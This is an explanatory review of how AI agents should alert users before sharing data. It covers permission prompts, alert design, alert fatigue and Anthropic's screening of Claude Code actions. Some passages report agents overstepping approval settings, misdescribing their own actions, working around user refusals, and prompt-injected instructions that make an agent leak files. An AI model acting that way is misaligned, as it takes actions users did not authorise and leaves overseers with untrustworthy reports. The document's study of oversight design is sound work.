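*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) argues that credential time limits designed for people are too loose for agents, because faster agents can do more damage in the same time. It proposes limiting how many times an agent can use a credential before requesting a new one. If the user has revoked permission, the request fails. An agent with a limit of 50 can therefore take at most 50 unauthorised actions, however fast it works.

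Parakhin compared the designs in a simulation of an agent that performs 100 operations per time step:

| Design | Unauthorised operations after revocation |
|---|---|
| Credential that expires after 60 steps | 6,000 |
| Check when the agent uses the credential | 2,400 |
| Immediate cancellation notice, 5 steps in transit | 500 |
| Limit of 50 uses | 50 |

These results follow almost directly from the assumptions, so they illustrate the arithmetic more than they test it. A limit of five uses would cut the traveller's 27 transfers to at most five. But each renewal takes time, so a low limit slows the agent down. The limit also applies to each credential separately, so three agents with one credential each can make 15 transfers in total. Because a limit treats all transfers alike, the first of the five could contain the diagnosis, so high-risk transfers still need a prompt or a block.

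### What A2A now provides

Alerts between agents are easier to build if the protocol supports them. Louck and colleagues criticised A2A for its missing notice and consent, long-lived tokens, overly broad permissions and lack of strong customer authentication, the kind of extra check that banks use for payments. Data Protection Report's *The biggest AI privacy problems no one is talking about* (2025), a legal commentary, also found no means of transparency or control over privacy, and described the protocol's privacy protections as little more than a request to follow the law and limit transfers of sensitive data.

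Louck and colleagues' seven proposals include explicit consent requests, short-lived tokens, narrower permissions and strong authentication. They also propose a direct channel between the user and the service, so the traveller could give the airline a passport number without any agent handling it. These proposals affect different parts of the decision rule. Short-lived tokens reduce exposure, narrow permissions reduce the loss from any one mistake, and a direct channel removes the risky transfer between agents. The researchers tested the modified protocol against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. It greatly reduced leaks of sensitive data and added little delay. These results are evidence that the protocol resists attack, but they don't show how well people judge consent requests.

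The current A2A protocol addresses part of the criticism. Version 1.0 came out in March 2026 and version 1.0.1 in May, according to *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), a post by AGNTCY, an open-source project that builds identity tools for agents. An agent can now pause a task in a state called "authorization required" and explain what it needs. The agent that requested the task can supply the permission, refuse it or negotiate. It can also pause its own task and pass the request up the chain until it reaches a person.

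But the protocol does not define what a permission covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it. AGNTCY quotes a newer draft that forbids agents from treating the pause itself as permission. Under the draft, a permission obtained through the pause also doesn't extend to later messages in the same task unless the implementer, the issuer or an extension specifies otherwise.

The pause also serves the agent that needs more authority, which is usually not the one about to disclose something. The insurer's agent, asking about the heart condition, would more naturally use another state, "input required", which signals that it needs more information. The assistant can then answer from the mailbox without consulting anyone. The protocol's description of these states doesn't require the assistant to ask the traveller first, so the assistant's maker has to add that step.

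Screening programs also have little information about what an A2A request will do. The request has no field that names the operation, and the receiving agent works out what to do from the text of the message. AGNTCY's approval tool can pause a call, send a prompt to the user's device and wait for an answer, but its rules depend on tool names. MCP calls include these names, but the tool would need an extension to work between A2A agents. A2A's "push notifications" do not prompt the user either, because they go to a web address that a program registers.

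### What products and research systems offer

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) compared 21 systems proposed between 2024 and 2026 that let individual users set permissions for an agent. They also tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026: the chatbots Claude and ChatGPT, the desktop agents Claude Cowork and Codex, and ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser.

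Twelve of the proposed systems aim to reduce the work of setting permissions, for example by accepting rules in ordinary language or predicting them from the task. Eleven express the rules in a formal language that leaves less room for misreading. Twelve enforce the rules predictably, through fixed code or the user's decision instead of a model's judgement. No system does all three. Only three systems rely on the user to judge actions as they come up, so most of this research is about deciding automatically which actions to block.

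The commercial agents rely much more on asking. Four of the five used approval prompts at least some of the time. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action that a permission covered, with no way to approve in advance. Its agent mode had no permission settings for the remote browser and used Gmail there without the approval that chat mode would have required. Whether ChatGPT asked for approval therefore depended on the mode, although the chance of harm and the size of the loss depend on the transfer.

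A setting that requires approval may not always prompt the user. With "Needs approval" selected, Claude created an email draft without asking, and a browser record showed that the system had marked the action as needing no approval. When the researchers asked why, Claude claimed to have inferred permission from their request. They reproduced the behaviour at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic. This case did little harm because a draft stays in the user's account. But the only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so a user who wanted a prompt every time could not get one. Codex had a clear switch for automatic review, which was off by default but applied to every tool in a session once the user turned it on.

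Withdrawing permission was also difficult. Once a user had let Claude Cowork read or delete files in a folder, the researchers found no way to withdraw that access within the app. New sessions started without it, but old ones kept it and the user could reopen them. The research systems did worse. Only six of the 21 clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and two of those six allowed it only between sessions. Two others learned from the user's choices but gave the user no way to reverse what they had learned. The tests date from mid-2026, and these products change quickly. But if a user cannot withdraw a permission while the agent is working, even a quick notification does little to reduce exposure, because the transfers continue until the session ends.

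## What an alert should say and when it should arrive

An alert is worth more when the user is more likely to catch the harm (h in the decision rule) and can still prevent more of the loss after catching it (r). Designers can raise h mainly by improving what the alert says, and r by sending it sooner.

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found that 15 of 21 agent products already ask the user to approve actions while the agent works. A typical prompt shows only the next action, which can reveal little, as with the supplier invoices hidden behind an ordinary file name.

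### What the user needs to see

To judge the reply to the insurer, the traveller needs six things on the screen:

- *The exact data.* "Health information" describes both a plain "yes" and the full diagnosis, so the alert should show the words that will leave.
- *The recipient.* The alert should name the company and not just "your insurance provider", since a fraudster's agent can also call itself an insurer.
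- *The purpose.* Without the insurer's question, the traveller cannot tell that one word would answer it.
- *The user's own restriction.* The traveller may have written "only tell companies what they ask for" weeks ago and forgotten it.
- *The combined effect of earlier steps.* If the insurer already has the traveller's name, the reply ties the diagnosis to a particular person.
- *The available actions.* The traveller should also learn what happens if they do nothing.

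Hossain and colleagues built a screen like this for the invoice case. It quotes the user's original restriction at the top. Below that, it shows the file's history next to the pending action's tool, file and recipient. A sentence directly above the buttons explains that the file came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would give those rows to the auditor. The reviewer can open the recorded events behind each statement.

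The order of information in an alert matters because many people read only part of a prompt. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and surveyed another 115. Fewer than half of the survey respondents (47.7%) said they read permission requests carefully, and a third said they skim. Some look for one detail, with 31.8% checking the named file and 25.2% the command or title. In the invoice case, those who check the file would have seen "report.csv" and learned nothing. An alert's title should therefore state the consequence, such as "Send your heart diagnosis to Northgate?"

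### Four screens and 80 reviewers

Hossain and colleagues tested how much a prompt's content changes people's decisions. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four screens. Each volunteer reviewed 12 requests from an agent working with email, cloud documents or purchasing, for a total of 960 decisions. Half of the requests would have broken the user's restriction.

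The first screen gave a short description of the action. The second added its exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third also showed the user's restriction and a full log of earlier steps in time order. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but organised them around the combined effect, as in the invoice screen above. It never included a judgement on whether a request broke the rules.

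| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension score | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Organised evidence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from the added facts, which cut unsafe approvals by 22.5 percentage points. Organising the same facts cut unsafe approvals by another 8.3 points. Adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios reduced that second estimate to 7.9 points, with a 95% credible interval from a 19.7-point fall to a 3.8-point rise. Organisation may therefore help a lot or not at all. Participants did decide about five seconds faster with the organised facts than with the full log.

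Approvals of legitimate requests also fell, so part of the change may be general reluctance. But they fell by only six points between the first and last screens, while approvals of harmful requests fell by 31, which means that reviewers became better at telling the two apart. Even with the best screen, reviewers approved about a quarter of the harmful requests. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, they approved seven of 30 with the log and the same number with the organised screen, possibly because a single sentence is too short to explain a long chain.

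The organised screen works better but takes twice as long to read, which affects the decision rule. If the short prompt costs the traveller $0.50 of time, as before, the organised screen costs $1.02, in proportion to the median times. For a possible loss of $2,000 and a 1% chance of harm, the organised screen reduces the expected loss by $6.17 more than the short prompt does, for an extra $0.52 of time. It also leads people to refuse about six more legitimate transfers in every 100, which would cancel the gain if each mistaken refusal cost about $98. If fewer than about one transfer in 1,200 is harmful, the extra reading time costs more than it saves. The organised screen is therefore worth using for high-risk transfers but not for seat preferences.

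These calculations probably overstate how well both screens would work in practice. The volunteers knew they were in a test, and half the requests they saw were harmful, so they had more reason to stay alert than a traveller whose assistant is nearly always right. They also judged the actions of only one agent, so applying the results to exchanges between two agents is an inference, though sending a file to an auditor is already a transfer.

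### Who should write the text

An alert is only useful if it describes what the agent is about to do, and agents often describe their own actions wrongly. In a preliminary study, Zhou, Weitekamp and colleagues watched eight people supervise commercial agents on five tasks. The most frequent error was a mismatch between the action the agent listed and the one it carried out. One agent planning a trip listed a click on 4 July as the start date, but its screenshot showed 9 July. An alert based on that list would have asked the traveller to approve the wrong date. Users seem to be aware of the problem. Of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues surveyed, 62.6% had doubts about whether agents do what they claim.

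The alert should therefore take its facts from the program that carries out the agent's calls, because that program has the actual recipient and message. This also protects against attackers, since hidden instructions in an email that make an agent send a file can also make it describe the file as harmless. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), which examines the programs that run language models as agents, warns that a model can give a calm explanation alongside a dangerous command. Its rule is to show the program's own warning first, in a separate labelled row, and the agent's words after it.

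The purpose is the hardest part to take from a record, because it often exists only in the agent's explanation. Research on phone apps suggests that such explanations are persuasive. In *Explanation Beats Context* (Elbitar, Schilling and colleagues, 2021), 473 people used mock-up apps that asked for access to data such as contacts or location. People granted access more often, and felt better about their decisions, when the app gave a reason for the request. A good explanation can help someone approve a reasonable request, but an agent could write an equally good one for a bad request. For a transfer to another agent, the alert can instead quote the question that the other agent sent. The insurer might still ask for more than it needs, but the traveller would at least see its actual words.

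The approval must also apply only to what the user saw. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a design for business software, saves the exact call when the agent requests approval and then runs the saved version, so the agent cannot change the recipient while the user is deciding. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, an opinion piece by a product developer, adds that an approval means nothing if the agent can approve its own request. For riskier requests, it recommends a step that the agent cannot perform, such as a fingerprint check.

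A trusted record can still mislead people if the program draws the wrong conclusion from it. The monitor that traces where a file's contents came from missed a few violations, and a clear, confident summary could make reviewers less likely to notice such a mistake. Hossain and colleagues therefore want every statement linked to its evidence and every gap in the record marked. Their volunteers saw only correct summaries, so the experiment does not show how many people would catch a wrong one.

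### Giving the user something to do

People dislike learning about a risk they cannot act on. In *PrivWeb*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built a browser add-on that controls what an agent can read on web pages. A small language model on the user's own computer finds personal data and hides it from the agent by default. For financial data, identity numbers, online identities and email addresses, the add-on pauses the agent until the user chooses "Allow" or "Deny". It highlights other personal data for about three seconds and lists it in a side panel without stopping the agent.

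In the user study, 14 people each completed two tasks with the full add-on, two with notices but no controls, and two with neither. Notices without controls caused more frustration than the full version. One participant said of them, "It's almost better not to tell me anything at all." Participants rated the full version higher for protecting personal data than either alternative, and 13 of the 14 preferred it. The other five measures of workload, including mental demand and effort, did not differ significantly, although a study this small could easily miss a modest difference. Participants often ignored notices that contained raw code or web addresses, but could act on a plain title such as "Tsinghua University personal transcript".

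These results show how protected people felt, and the add-on's technical limits suggest they may have felt safer than they were. Its model correctly detected 75.4% of personal data on average and 72.5% of identity numbers. Users could hide a missed item by clicking on it, but seldom did. The add-on also classes health information as only moderately sensitive, so an agent would have to stop and ask before reading an email address, but reading a diagnosis would produce only a quiet notice.

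The options an alert offers also affect what people agree to. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) tested ConLeash, a program that checks an agent's calls to MCP tools. When an agent tries to email a financial report, an ordinary prompt offers "Allow" or "Always Allow", and the second covers every future email with any attachment. ConLeash lets the user choose which files the agent may attach and who may receive them. It saves the choice as a rule and asks again when a call goes beyond it.

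Sixteen people tried both kinds of prompt on recordings of agents at work, completing three tasks with each. In four of the six tasks, the agent went further than the user had asked, for example by emailing confidential revenue figures to outside contractors. With ConLeash, 46.3% of decisions were lasting permissions, each covering a limited set of files, recipients or actions, compared with 13.3% for ordinary prompts. ConLeash let 41.9% of the agent's calls through under permissions that participants had already given. Fifteen participants preferred it, and their median confidence that later actions would stay within what they intended rose from 3 to 5 out of 5.

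In three further tasks with a live agent, participants wrote bans in their own words. ConLeash correctly enforced 45 of the 48. The other three, such as "don't touch my photos", were too vague.

More lasting permissions and higher confidence don't prove that people refuse more harmful requests. Before the study, 13 of the 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away, and someone who does that may also pick the broadest option on a better menu. Still, narrow options would have suited Matt Robb, who might have let Muse answer buyers' questions but approved pickups himself. Limits on sharing personal data need to cover the content as well as the recipient. Otherwise, permission to answer an insurer's health questions could let an agent send either a "yes" or the whole diagnosis.

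*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends adding a "Modify" button to "Approve" and "Reject", so that the user can edit the action before it goes ahead. This can help when an agent shares too much, because the best answer is often to shorten the message.

An alert should also let people make clear what they are refusing. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that, after several refusals, the coding agent Codex stopped asking and continued the task another way. The practitioner could not tell whether the new method respected the refusals. The researchers recommend separate options for rejecting one action and ruling out a whole approach. The traveller could then choose between "don't send this text" and "don't tell this insurer about my health".

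### When to interrupt

An approval prompt for a high-risk transfer has to appear after the agent drafts the message and before the agent sends it. Other alerts can come earlier or later. According to *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), earlier research on alerts treats timing as a balance among the importance of the message, the expected delay, the person's attention and the disruption the alert would cause.

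Early checks are especially useful if later steps build on a mistake. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, the time saved by checking during a task depended on when the agent made its mistake. Compared with a single check at the end, checks during the task saved about 29% of the time when the mistake came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but took 4.5% longer when it came late. Each check also took 38% less time, because people only had to review the latest steps. Although every check interrupted them, 77% disagreed that the checks disrupted their work.

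The tasks were online shopping, image editing and a cooking game, none of which involved the participants' private data. But choosing the wrong recipient can also affect later steps in a task. Before contacting any insurers, the assistant could show the traveller a short plan of who will receive what, and one correction might prevent several bad transfers. The assistant would still need the prompt for the health answer, because the insurer asks its question only later.

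A permission request is harder to judge when it arrives long before the data is needed. In Elbitar and colleagues' study of phone apps, people who got no explanation rated their decisions more favourably when the request appeared as they used the relevant feature than when it appeared as the app opened. They also granted more requests, but that isn't evidence of better judgement. Robb gave his permission at set-up, before he had a buyer or message to consider.

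Users disagree about when notices should arrive. Before designing PrivWeb, Zhang and colleagues interviewed 15 people who had used agents. Some wanted notices before a task so that nothing would disturb them during it. Others wanted notices afterwards, as a record or a chance to delete data, though one of them expected to skip such notices.

A product can combine three forms of alert:

| Form | What the user can still do | Best suited to |
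|---|---|---|
| Interruption that holds the transfer | Prevent or edit it | High-risk transfers, such as a diagnosis or passport number |
| Quiet notification within seconds | Stop further transfers and limit the damage | Moderately risky transfers, such as a card number that the bank can replace |
| Daily digest | Notice patterns and change the rules | Routine transfers, such as dates and seat preferences |

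These pairings follow from the decision rule, not from an experiment. If the traveller gets a digest at 8pm, they learn of a 9am transfer 11 hours after it happened, and by then the assistant, at its normal pace, will have made about 27 more transfers. But a digest can group the day's transfers by company and show things that a single notification can't, such as four companies having the same passport number.

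A quiet notification needs to make the next step obvious. *Understanding Users' Interaction with Login Notifications* (Markert, Golla and colleagues, 2022) studied warnings of new account logins with 229 participants. Participants recognised their own logins but needed more help to stop malicious ones. Notifications about agents are harder to judge because the user did not make the transfer and has no memory of it. So the message should show the data and the reason for sending it, and include a button that pauses the assistant or withdraws its permission.

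### Phone, app or email

A phone notification is the quickest way to reach someone away from their computer, but people nearby can read a lock screen. The lock-screen message should say something like "Your travel assistant needs a decision" and leave out private details such as a diagnosis. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* recommends that a notification on a locked device let the user deny a request but not approve it, and that a request with a warning never have one-tap approval. This makes approval slower, but the user can reverse a mistaken refusal and can seldom undo a mistaken disclosure.

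Lock screens can also show less intrusive information. In *Privacy at a Glance*, Wilkinson, Bahirat and colleagues (2020) designed eight displays that show which data a phone's apps are sharing. A similar display for an assistant could show how many companies had received personal data that day.

The app has enough space for the full message, the user's restriction and links to the evidence. But users won't see an alert in a closed app, so for urgent decisions the phone notification should open the right screen in the app.

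Email suits the daily digest because people can keep and search it. Email is a poor channel for approvals because the travel assistant has access to the mailbox. An attacker who took control of the assistant could make it delete a warning or follow an approval link. Criminals can also imitate the emails.

When alerts reach several devices, the program has to match each answer to the right request. If the traveller stops the assistant on a laptop and then taps "Approve" on an old phone notification, nothing should be sent. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* therefore requires the program to withdraw every open request when the user stops the assistant, and to tell the model that nobody refused the requests, so that the model doesn't mistake the stop for a decision about the data.

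### Two alerts for the same transfer

Suppose the insurer's question about heart treatment ends with "details optional". The screening program cannot tell whether the assistant's long reply is excessive, so it asks the traveller. Northgate is an invented insurer. A poor alert might read:

> **Your assistant needs permission**
>
> To get you the best quote, your assistant would like to share some information with your insurance provider.
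>
> [Allow] [Always allow] [Deny]

A good one might read:

An alert should arrive before the assistant shares sensitive information, and it should show the exact message. Suppose an assistant arranging a trip is about to tell Northgate Travel Insurance, "Yes. Atrial fibrillation, treated with bisoprolol at Riverside Heart Clinic." The alert asks the user, "Send your heart diagnosis to Northgate Travel Insurance?" It shows the message with Northgate's question, "Treatment for a heart condition in the past two years? Details optional," and the user's instruction from 2 May, "Only tell companies what they ask for." It also gives the assistant's reason for including the details, which is that they may speed up the quote. It warns that Northgate has had the user's name since 10:42, so it could link the details to the user, and that the user cannot take them back. Links open the clinic's letter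 and the 10:42 message. The user can send only "Yes", edit the message, send it as written, or not send it. If the user doesn't answer, the assistant sends nothing and continues with the flights and hotel.

The second title names the data and the company, so someone who reads only the title learns what is at stake. In the first alert, "some information" could mean a travel date. The exact message reveals the medicine and the clinic, and the insurer's question shows that neither is necessary. The traveller can judge the reply against their old instruction, without the program declaring that the reply breaks it.

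The effect line connects the reply to a message that the traveller may never have seen, and the links let them check the claim. The poor alert opens with the assistant's sales pitch, while the good alert puts the assistant's reason below the recorded facts and labels it, so the traveller can consider it without mistaking it for a recorded fact.

The buttons differ too. "Always allow" would turn a decision about one question into a rule for future ones. "Send only 'Yes'" comes first because it reveals the least while still getting the quote. The good alert takes longer to read, so people would not want 60 of them a day.

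The last line is there so that the traveller knows what happens if they don't reply. Four of the five programs tested for *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* wait indefinitely for an answer. A traveller who doesn't know this could leave a prompt unanswered, assume the assistant had gone ahead, and set off without insurance.

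## How quickly people stop reading alerts

The decision rule assumed that the traveller catches half of the harmful transfers that an alert shows. Measured rates vary widely, and the largest experiment on AI agents produced one of the lowest. People supervising a coding agent in that experiment caught about one planted danger in seven, and those who had already answered 50 prompts caught about one in 20.

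*Alert fatigue* is the decline in attention to alerts as they repeat, mostly without consequence. Several causes can produce it or something that looks like it. People get used to a prompt that always looks the same, and they learn that alerts are usually false alarms. They also overlook rare dangers and hurry because they want to finish something else. Some of these causes don't depend on repetition. For example, a hurried traveller can miss a bad data transfer on the first prompt. The causes also call for different remedies. Much of the evidence predates AI agents and comes from browsers, consent dialogs and phones.

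### Getting used to the prompt

People respond less and less to something that keeps recurring without consequences, just as they stop noticing a ticking clock. This is called habituation. Because people react to how an alert looks, changing its appearance can regain some of their attention, and a new alert that resembles an old one may get none.

The habit of accepting without reading can spread from one kind of dialog to another. *Trained to accept?* (2010) tested 12 versions of a consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. People were less likely to consent when the request was polite or the button labels stressed that the choice was voluntary, although social psychologists had found that politeness helps. The researchers' explanation is that people had clicked through so many software licences that the more a dialog resembled one, the more blindly they accepted it.

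Those users brought the habit from other software. A traveller who has dismissed thousands of cookie banners may treat the assistant's first prompt the same way if it has a similar grey box and "Allow" button. People may dismiss phone permission screens out of habit too. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2012 study in which few people paid attention to, or understood, the permission screens shown when they installed an app, though people may also ignore a screen because they don't understand it.

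### Learning that most alarms are false

A nurse whose monitor sounds each time a sensor slips off a finger has good reason to doubt the next alarm. The nurse still hears the alarm but has learned that it usually means a loose sensor, so a new sound would not help for long.

Browser warnings are the best-measured case outside AI. In spring and early summer 2013, Chrome and Firefox recorded responses to more than 25 million security warnings from users who had agreed to share their data. A certificate warning appears when the browser cannot confirm a website's identity, which can be due to an attack or a badly configured server. Earlier research had found false warnings on about a fifth of the thousand most popular secure sites. Chrome users clicked through 70.2% of certificate warnings, 23.2% of malware warnings and 18.0% of phishing warnings. Firefox users clicked through less often, at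 33.0%, 7.2% and 9.1% respectively.

People do respond to warnings that seem meaningful. In the browser records, a majority of users heeded five of the six types of warning. Wang and colleagues repeat a common exaggeration when they write that users click through more than 90% of certificate warnings without reading them.

People also spent less time on the warnings they saw most. About half of the clicks through the most common certificate warning, for an unknown issuer, came within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for the rarer expired-certificate warning. Habituation or a reasonable belief that the warning is false could explain this, but the records contain too little about each person over time to tell these explanations apart.

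In the trip example, a traveller could quickly learn to distrust prompts. With the invented risks used earlier, a harmful transfer occurs about once every 28 days. If the assistant asks about all 60 daily transfers, the traveller answers roughly 1,700 prompts for each harmful one. If it asks only about the three high-risk transfers, the number falls to 100.

A study of code review covers a longer period. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 11,429 reviews over seven months by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed changes that AI agents had proposed to public software projects. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% and requests for changes halved from 11.2% to 5.6%. Between the first and last tenths, approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4% and the number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Overall, 52%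 of reviewers became more approving, but 28% became less so.

The reviewers had not simply become more lenient, since approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June. Approval of agents' work was more closely related to how many reviews a person had done than to the date, which is evidence against agents improving for everyone at once.

Still, reviewers may have been right to relax, because the agents were updated during the study and their code may have improved. The researchers had no direct measure of code quality. Yu and colleagues attribute the falling number of comments to habit, because they would expect a reviewer with well-founded trust to inspect the code as closely as before. That argument is weak, since better code leaves less to comment on and it is sensible to check a reliable agent less. Reviewers' median response time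 also rose from 3.9 hours early in the study to 13.5 hours late in it, which the researchers attribute mostly to a growing queue. The study is good evidence that scrutiny fell, but it doesn't show whether scrutiny fell too far.

### Looking for something that is almost never there

A rested person who reads every alert can still miss a danger because it is rare. Suppose a prompt shows a suspicious detail, such as an unfamiliar recipient, that is ten times as common in harmful transfers as in harmless ones. If p is the share of transfers that are harmful, then:

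chance of harm after seeing the detail = 10p ÷ (10p + 1 − p)

If half of all transfers are harmful, the detail raises the chance that this one is harmful to 91%. If one in 100 is, the chance is 9%, and if one in 1,700 is, it is 0.6%. A traveller who ignores the detail in the last case will be right more than 99 times in 100, but will also let the harmful transfer through. Airport security staff face the same problem when they screen luggage for weapons.

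Experiments that contain many harmful requests, such as the study of four approval screens, therefore probably overstate how well people review requests in everyday use. Yan had 34 people approve or deny every action that an assistant proposed during a simulated day. Seven of the 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, and participants blocked an average of 59.6% of those seven. Even then, about a third of participants let the assistant read private messages, and about a third let it read recent bank transactions, although neither was part of the task.

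### Wanting to finish

Alerts usually interrupt people who are trying to do something else. In a laboratory study of certificate warnings, done long before AI agents, 46% of participants said afterwards that they had clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to complete the task. Heeding the warning would have kept them from the page they needed.

People working with AI describe the same pressure. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an interview study of oversight, found that participants under time pressure put completing the task before understanding how the AI had produced its output. They also deliberately checked less when they thought little was at stake. One software practitioner with three hours to deliver a piece of work told Salerno and colleagues, "I'm not going to read anything." He would test the result afterwards and ship it if it worked. That plan is tolerable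 for code but not for sharing data, because a disclosure can't be taken back.

People absorbed in a task can also miss trouble that is in plain view. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks to do with an agent, such as choosing the best candidate from a set of applications, and secretly had the agent work against them. Only 8.6% noticed. The study measured whether people became suspicious of an agent's work, which is harder than judging a prompt that contains a direct question.

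### One dangerous command in each session

Anthropic ran the most direct test of how well people read an agent's prompts. Its coding agent, Claude Code, traditionally asked users before running commands on their computers. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in August that, for most subscribers, a second AI model would screen the actions instead, and gave the test as one reason.

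Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the ordinary one. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous ran even if the tester approved it. The vendor recorded each tester's answer, and Anthropic tested its screening program on the same commands.

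The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The program blocked 937, or 89.0%. Anthropic reports that the program blocked 800 commands that people approved and that people refused six that the program allowed. The remaining numbers follow from the totals:

| | People refused | People approved |
|---|---|---|
| Program blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Program allowed | 6 | 110 |

The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the program missed, about 5%. If they had checked every command after the program, they would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

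Testers also did worse later in a session. About 17% of those who met the dangerous command early blocked it, compared with about 5% of those who met it after 50 or more prompts. The program's rate stayed flat. But each tester met only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and Anthropic does not report how many testers were in each group or how alike the groups were. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking through them quickly from the start.

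Even if the decline is real, it explains only a small part of the failure. People already missed about 83% of the dangerous commands early in a session. They may have brought the habit of approving from earlier work, as the users of the privacy tool did. The dangerous command also appeared only once in a session, and they wanted to finish a paid task. Anthropic's study cannot separate these causes, but it suggests that fewer prompts alone would not make careless reviewers careful.

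Catch rates this low change the decision rule. With the earlier example of a $2,000 loss and a prompt that costs $0.50 of the traveller's time, the results are:

| Share of harmful transfers caught | Value of asking at a 1% chance of harm | Asking breaks even when |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, as assumed earlier | $9.50 | 1 transfer in 2,000 is harmful |
| 17% | $2.90 | 1 in 680 is harmful |
| 5% | $0.50 | 1 in 200 is harmful |

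Asking about all 60 transfers was worth $5.70 a day when the traveller caught half of the harmful ones, but it loses about $26 a day if a tired traveller catches only 5%. The program should also block more transfers without asking. At a 1% chance of harm, it should block any transfer with a benefit below about $19.70, up from $10.60, because the tired traveller would stop so few of the harmful ones.

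These rates are for shell commands, so applying them to data transfers is an inference. A shell command is hard to read, even for a professional, while most people would understand a prompt that asks "Send your heart diagnosis to Northgate?" But the testers' command was clearly dangerous, and a transfer can be harmful without looking unusual.

### How far to trust the experiment

The testers had little at stake, because they were not working on their own projects and a deleted file in a test environment harms nobody. Research on browsers suggests that this matters. In two laboratory studies, people clicked through a slightly older version of Firefox's certificate warning 55% to 80% of the time, but the rate in ordinary use was 33%. Some of the difference comes from changes in wording, but the laboratory setting probably also made people careless. Claude Code users with real work at stake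 may therefore catch more than the testers' 13.6%, but they would have to catch more than six times as much to match the program.

Anthropic examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to share data. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated screening. These results partly answer the objection about laboratory evidence, but users chose their own mode, and those who approve by hand may do riskier work. The sample also includes only sessions that already looked suspicious.

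Anthropic has an interest in the result, since it sells Claude Code and published the experiment to explain a change in the product. An outside vendor recorded the answers, which helps, but Anthropic designed the comparison and chose what to report. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about the announcement, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that confirmation fatigue is real and that screening is better than constant approval. He also pointed out that screening would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about attacks that hide instructions in text.

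Anthropic had been more cautious about an earlier version of the program. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that this version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far, and calls the change "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action. The planted commands were obvious, and both people and programs would probably do worse on dangers that depend on what the user meant.

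### Reading the approval rates

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August figures, and its earlier article put the rate at 93%. People often quote such numbers as proof that nobody reads the prompts, but they prove little on their own. Most commands that a coding agent runs are harmless, and a perfect reviewer would approve all of those. Let d be the share of prompts that are harmful, h the share of harmful ones that people refuse, and f the share of harmless ones that they refuse. Then:

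refusal rate = d × h + (1 − d) × f

If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, a reviewer who catches every harmful prompt will have a refusal rate only 0.1 percentage points higher than one who catches none, so a 3% refusal rate could come from either. The rise in the approval rate from 93% to 97% is also not clear evidence of growing fatigue, since reviewers would approve more prompts if the agents had improved.

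Another comparison from Anthropic seems more telling. When Claude presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39% of the time, which shows that the same people can still refuse. But they may reject a plan that poses no danger because it is incomplete or takes the wrong approach, and a plan is easier to understand than a command. The contrast suggests that people pay more attention to fewer, larger decisions, though it cannot show how many dangerous plans they would catch.

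The 13.6% from the experiment is more informative than either approval rate because Anthropic knew which prompts were dangerous. Testing whether travellers read an assistant's prompts would likewise require knowing which transfers were dangerous.

Approval rates also mislead systems that predict a person's privacy choices from earlier answers. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a deadline rather than what the person wants. If the traveller approves 40 messages to hotels without reading them, an assistant that treats this as a preference will send the next 40 without asking.

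### When people turn the prompts off

Many people turn off prompts that keep appearing. According to Anthropic's August figures, 62% of Claude Code users had either used the mode that bypasses permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which let an agent do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that allowed some shell commands without asking. Some of these rules permitted any command, and many others were broad enough to have the same effect.

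These statistics are better evidence of impatience with prompts than the 97% is, because the user has to take a deliberate step to avoid them. But these users were not necessarily all reckless. The 62% includes people who clicked "don't ask again" only once, for a harmless command, and a developer may sensibly bypass prompts on an isolated machine that holds no private data.

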